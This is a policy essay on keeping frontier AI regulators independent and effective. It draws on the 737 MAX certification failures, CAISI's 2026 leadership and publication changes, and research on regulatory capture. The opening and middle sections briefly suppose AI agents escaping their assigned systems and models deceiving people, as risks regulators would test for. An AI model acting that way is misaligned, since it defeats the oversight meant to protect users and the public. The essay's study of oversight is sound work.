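The most direct check would be to compare test results with what happens later. Before each release, a regulator would write down what its tests implied, such as "this model can't complete an attack on a medium-sized company without help" or "fewer than one agent in 10,000 will leave its assigned system". It would seal these predictions and open them six months later, when some could be checked against the developer's logs and what users and attackers had done with the model. Officials could reasonably base decisions on the tests if the predictions usually held, and would know which tests to distrust if models kept doing things the tests had ruled out.

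Catastrophes are too rare to score in this way, so a regulator would have to rely on the steps that come before one. Repeating the biology trial with current models would be especially valuable, because it would show whether a year and a half of higher scores has changed what a beginner can do in a laboratory.

Process reviews should also be checked against later incidents. An examiner could grade how well each company detects and investigates problems, then see whether the companies with better grades found their next incidents sooner. With five major American developers, one year of results would prove very little. But if the companies with the best grades were regularly the last to notice what their agents had done, examiners would have to change what they look at.

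## Whether a regulator can stay independent

An examiner who finds a weakness at a company may not report it. They may hope to work there one day, they may have come to trust the company's engineers more than their own doubts, or their superiors may not want to hear about it. The risk is high for a regulator that keeps up with frontier AI, because it has to stay in close, constant contact with very few companies.

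### Jobs, money and a shared outlook

In 1971 the economist George Stigler wrote that regulation, as a rule, "is acquired by the industry and designed and operated primarily for its benefit". Dickinson, who quotes him, gives the usual explanation. A company can gain or lose a great deal from one rule, while each member of the public loses only a little, so the company lobbies and the public mostly doesn't. When a regulator comes to serve the firms it oversees in this way, it is called regulatory capture.

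Material capture works through money and jobs. AI laboratories pay far more than governments do, so an official who wants to move to one has a lot to gain from staying on good terms with the laboratories. An official can lose independence without being bribed, just by not wanting to be remembered as the person who delayed a release.

Cultural capture occurs when officials adopt the assumptions of the company they regulate. Officials who talk to a company's staff every day tend to do this, especially when they admire them. Frontier AI regulators are probably more exposed to this than banking regulators, since many evaluators trained alongside the developers and read the same research. Cultural capture is also harder to notice than material capture, because to the official it feels like learning how the company works.

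Supervision makes both problems worse. A supervisor has much more room to be lenient than an official enforcing a fixed limit. Much of the work is confidential, because companies share their secrets more freely that way, so outsiders rarely see when a supervisor does a company a favour. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, an American bank regulator, tends to station examiners at the banks. In 2019 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded that the regulator could do more to address the risk of capture.

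British bank supervisors mostly work from their own offices. AI supervisors could also do much of their reading in their own offices and visit the company only to work on the model itself. They would miss some of the casual conversations in which people reveal things unintentionally.

### Boeing and the 737 MAX

The FAA delegates some of the work of checking new airliners to manufacturers under a programme that Congress mandated, as Good Morning America explains. Boeing employees known as authorised representatives examine Boeing's designs on the FAA's behalf, while Boeing pays their salaries.

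The 737 MAX entered service in 2017 with new flight control software called MCAS, which could push the aircraft's nose down without the pilots' input. The aircraft had two sensors measuring the angle between its wings and the oncoming air, but MCAS relied on only one. The House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee (2020) pointed out that this broke an FAA requirement. Two 737 MAX aircraft crashed less than five months apart, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a single faulty sensor activated MCAS and the pilots could not counteract it.

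Some people at Boeing had seen part of the danger. In 2016 an authorised representative, whose job was to watch over Boeing's work for the FAA, raised concerns inside the company but did not pass them to the FAA, which didn't find out. Boeing did not change the design adequately. Business Jet Traveler reports that House investigators listed Boeing's failure to deal with such concerns among the core causes, including a concern about MCAS activating repeatedly.

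The Transportation Department inspector general's 2021 report, *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight*, found that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS, the 737 MAX's flight-control software, until after the first crash. The FAA and Boeing had followed the established process, but the FAA's guidance did not deal properly with adding new technology to an existing aircraft. Peter DeFazio, who chaired the House transportation committee, said of the plane that "it was compliant and not safe, and people died". An AI regulator could easily leave a similar gap in its guidance, since developers often give existing models new tools.

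Boeing bears much of the blame. The House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee's *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020) lists faulty assumptions by Boeing's engineers and a lack of transparency by its managers alongside "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA". The Democratic majority's staff wrote that report, but the Republican-led Senate Commerce Committee was also critical. Its investigators concluded that Boeing had improperly influenced the FAA's simulator tests of how fast pilots react to an MCAS failure. The FAA ran those tests after the crashes, while deciding whether the aircraft could fly again. The investigators also thought that senior FAA leaders might have obstructed the inspector general's review. If a regulator can stay this close to a company after two disasters, we can't rely on a scandal at an AI company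 to restore its regulator's independence.

In December 2020, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which requires manufacturers to give the FAA safety-critical information about their designs. The FAA approves the people who act for it inside the company. Managers may not interfere with these people's work, and the company may not stop them from talking to the FAA directly. FAA supervisors may not oversee a company that employed them within the past year.

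The law kept delegation, presumably because the FAA could not replace Boeing's engineers. Two months later the inspector general was still unsure that the FAA could spot the next serious problem in Boeing's delegated unit, and made 14 recommendations. The FAA accepted them all. Gates (2021), in *Watchdog highlights ‘weaknesses’ in FAA oversight, urges further reform*, quotes the inspector general's conclusion that "much work remains". Two months was too soon to judge the new law, but the right to speak directly to the regulator addresses the 2016 failure and would cost an AI company almost nothing. OpenAI's terms for its embedded assessors do roughly the opposite, because they bring the company in when an unapproved employee approaches an assessor.

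### CAISSI in 2026

Politicians can also compromise a regulator. In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, to run its testing centre. Transformer reports that the White House removed him four days into the job, and that people attributed the decision partly to the administration's antipathy towards Anthropic. But a department official told Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, that the department had decided to go in a different direction. Axios reported that Chris Fall, who got the job instead, resigned in July after three months. The director of NIST, the centre's parent institute, has also run the centre since then.

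Burns's dismissal shows how hard it is to find someone who is both expert in frontier AI and independent of the companies that build it. Someone who knows frontier models well enough to lead the centre has very likely worked for one of those companies. A government could reasonably exclude such a person from decisions about a former employer. Dismissing them altogether leaves far fewer experts to choose from, and means that the choice of who tests every company's models can depend on a quarrel with one company.

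The centre also became less open. In May the department removed a section of its website about testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. In June officials told the centre to pause its public reports while the government carried out the president's executive order on AI, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

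The centre kept publishing for a time. NIST (2026) released its assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, on 17 July. UK AISI and CAISI (2026) jointly published a preliminary assessment of the cyber capabilities of Kimi K3, another Chinese model. Even the reports on Chinese models seem to have become narrower. In a letter to the commerce secretary, Ro Khanna (2026), a Democratic congressman, complained that the latest ones no longer covered propaganda and censorship, which the centre was supposed to study under the administration's own AI plan. He also asked what justified blocking the centre's reports on models. By November, the Associated Press was reporting that the centre had stopped publishing its research. An agency that is allowed to report the faults of foreign models but not American ones gives the public a lopsided picture, even if every report is accurate.

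In October the White House planned to move three of the centre's senior officials into its own offices, where they would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. According to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, an official cited coordination problems with the Commerce Department and wanted the centre's leaders closer to where the White House makes decisions on AI. A month later, the Associated Press described the reporting arrangement as informal. Critics told the AP that officials might alter or mute the centre's findings to please the industry, while others thought being closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money (ABC News).

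There is some evidence for the second view. The centre's tests had little influence on the export controls in June, and findings can't protect anyone if nobody in power reads them. In Britain, UK AISI's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is also the prime minister's AI adviser, and Transformer credits the institute with more influence across government than its American counterpart.

UK AISI still publishes its work, whereas the American centre has lost the right to do so. A White House office will make better decisions if it gets the centre's findings early. But if it also decides whether anyone else may see them, outsiders can't tell whether politics has changed a result. The American arrangement would be much easier to defend if the centre had kept the right to publish.

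The centre's official duties also conflict. NIST lists among them both evaluating models for national security risks and guarding American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments, so the same staff are supposed to find fault with American models and protect their makers abroad. The bill that a House committee advanced in June would order a study of whether to make the centre a separate agency within the Commerce Department. Some lawmakers have also discussed moving it to the Department of Energy, War or State. Such a move might reduce the conflict with Commerce's mission of promoting growth, but the centre would still answer to a secretary whom the president can dismiss.

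### Presidential regulation

Direct control by the White House has the obvious attraction of speed. Meyer and Sitaraman's *Presidential Regulation* describes how presidents can govern the economy by imposing rules themselves, without waiting for Congress or a regulatory agency. Their authority comes from the Constitution or from laws that empower the president directly, often in very broad terms. Courts defer to presidents more than to agencies, especially on foreign affairs and national security. Presidents can also skip most of the procedure, because the law that usually makes an agency publish a proposed rule and invite comments doesn't apply to them, according to a Jotwell review of the article.

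Presidents of both parties regulate this way. Joe Biden created rules for AI developers, and Donald Trump in his first term restricted the equipment that American telecoms companies could buy. Meyer and Sitaraman expect more such regulation, partly because Congress is deadlocked and partly because the Supreme Court has made it harder for agencies to defend ambitious rules. This is a problem for anyone who wants an expert AI agency, because judges who distrust agencies may push regulation towards the president, whom they check less.

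Ramzanali and Lenhart apply the term "presidential regulation" to the restrictions on Anthropic and OpenAI in June. The term fits only loosely, because Meyer and Sitaraman distinguish it from cases in which a president directs an agency's use of its own powers, and the letter to Anthropic came from the Commerce Department. Still, the restrictions had much the same advantages and drawbacks as presidential regulation. The government acted within days, but companies could not read the standard it was applying or count on it to stay the same. Meyer and Sitaraman consider presidential regulation less transparent, accountable and stable than either legislation or ordinary agency rules.

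A statute could keep some of the speed by letting an agency head halt a model at once for a few weeks, provided the agency published its reasons and a court could review them. The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders come fairly close to this, except that the secretary of commerce would issue them. The secretary is a member of the president's cabinet, so companies might think the White House could have orders dropped for its friends or issued unfairly against its enemies.

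### Evaluators who depend on the companies

Private evaluators are more independent of the White House but usually have closer ties to the industry. Each company in Trump's September accord with AI companies agreed to an audit by an outside firm, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. The administration hasn't said how it will check that the audits happen. Anthropic's leaked draft bill would have developers pay their evaluators a fee that doesn't depend on the result, but an evaluator who wanted next year's contract would still have a reason to please the developer.

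The best evidence on independence comes from a two-year experiment on pollution audits that the economist Esther Duflo and three colleagues ran in the Indian state of Gujarat. Normally each factory chose and paid its own auditor, and the auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were usually higher. In the experiment, auditors were assigned to factories at random and paid from a central fund, and other inspectors rechecked some of their readings. The auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories cut their pollution.

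A government could copy most of this for AI. Developers would pay into a fund, and the regulator would assign the evaluators. Rechecking would be harder, because two honest evaluators may disagree about whether a model deceives people, while two inspectors measuring smoke from the same chimney should get similar results. Assigning evaluators would also slow the work somewhat, since an evaluator who is new to a company needs time to learn its systems.

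Even an unpaid evaluator depends on the company for access if no law guarantees it, and the company could end that access after a harsh report. This doesn't always deter criticism. METR said publicly that Anthropic's August risk report understated how fast the company's work was speeding up. But METR is well known, and a company that cut off its access would attract attention. A company might reduce a smaller group's access without the public noticing.

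Paul Christiano, who used to lead alignment work at OpenAI, is head of AI safety at the American centre, and Transformer reports that many consider its technical staff among the strongest in Washington. A regulator that refused to hire from the laboratories would avoid some conflicts of interest but lose many of the people best able to catch a developer's mistakes. It would do better to hire them and, as American aviation law now requires, bar them from overseeing their former employer for a year.

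### What the safeguards cost

Fixed terms are meant to let a director deliver bad news without being dismissed for it, but American experience is discouraging. Members of the Federal Trade Commission have seven-year terms, yet in March 2025 Trump dismissed its two Democratic members before their terms ended. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, now helps to lead a White House task force on AI that reports to the president, while his agency investigates AI companies. A fixed term protects a director only if the courts enforce it. It does little to reduce a regulator's speed or expertise, apart from the risk of being stuck with a poor director.

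Rotation is more disruptive. Wills suggests moving supervisors between companies at least every five years so that they bring "fresh eyes". The New York Fed's team heads left after an average of 2.3 years, and a change of teams helped to delay action at Silicon Valley Bank. An AI regulator could get some of the benefit with less disruption through what bank supervisors call horizontal examinations, which Wills also recommends. In these, one team studies a single question at every company, such as how quickly staff explain security alerts. A resident team that had got used to one company's slow answers would then see how that company compared with the others.

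Cooling-off periods, which temporarily stop officials from joining a company they have overseen, directly address material capture, but they also put off recruits. Someone who earns UK AISI's top salary of about $196,000 and could earn $1 million at a laboratory would give up roughly $800,000 during a one-year ban. The agency could pay people their old salary while they waited. If 12 of its 120 supervisors left each year, that would cost at most $2.4 million, or about 4% of the $54 million that the upper staffing estimate implies. This would make up for only part of the loss, so the bans should be short. Wills mentions several years, but the field changes so fast that an expert kept away for that long would come back badly out of date, and much of the confidential information they carried would be stale after one year.

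A levy set by law prevents a company from cutting an evaluator's pay after a bad report, and it gives politicians fewer chances to underfund an agency. The American centre, for example, has about $15 million to spend in 2026, but $5 million of that comes from a temporary loan. When lawmakers tried to authorise more in June, a procedural rule capped the figure at $20 million. The levy's main drawback is that Congress would have to give up some control over the agency's budget.

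Of all the safeguards, a duty to publish may offer the most protection for the effort it takes. It would have made the June pause illegal instead of a policy choice. Publishing also gives an agency allies. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, asked the White House to let the centre publish again, citing the value of its earlier reports on security flaws in Chinese models (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Khanna, a Democrat, made a similar complaint six weeks later. Writing a public version takes staff time, and some details would help attackers, so the law should allow redactions and delays but require the agency to say when it has made them.

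Several evaluators with separate funding are harder to capture than one. After the second 737 MAX crash, China grounded the aircraft within a day and the European regulator did so the day after that. The FAA followed on the third day, when almost every other regulator had already acted. Foreign regulators could act first because they didn't need the FAA's permission. British and European testers could provide a similar check on frontier AI if they had their own right of access. They would add little delay if they worked at the same time as the Americans, though each country would be competing for the same few experts. Competition among evaluators works badly when the developer chooses between them, so the benefit depends on someone else choosing.

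### Catching capture early

Capture is hard to prove because a lenient decision may be correct. A regulator could have two teams assess the same company separately, one that has supervised it for years and one that is new to it. If the long-serving team is less worried, it may have been captured, or it may know the company better. Incidents over the following year would help show which, and a pattern should appear after several such comparisons.

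Career records could help test whether the prospect of a job at a company makes examiners more lenient with it. If examiners who later joined a company had treated it more leniently in their last year than colleagues who reviewed the same evidence, the case for longer cooling-off periods would be strong. With about a hundred examiners, collecting enough cases might take a decade, so governments should start keeping these records when they hire the first examiners.

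Outsiders could detect political pressure sooner if an agency logged every request from a company or an elected official to change, delay or withhold a finding, and released the log a year later. For CAISI, a simpler sign is which models it publishes assessments of. If it publishes a critical assessment of an American model while its leaders report to the White House, defenders of the new arrangement will have a good argument, but if it publishes only on Chinese models, or not at all, critics will have the better case.
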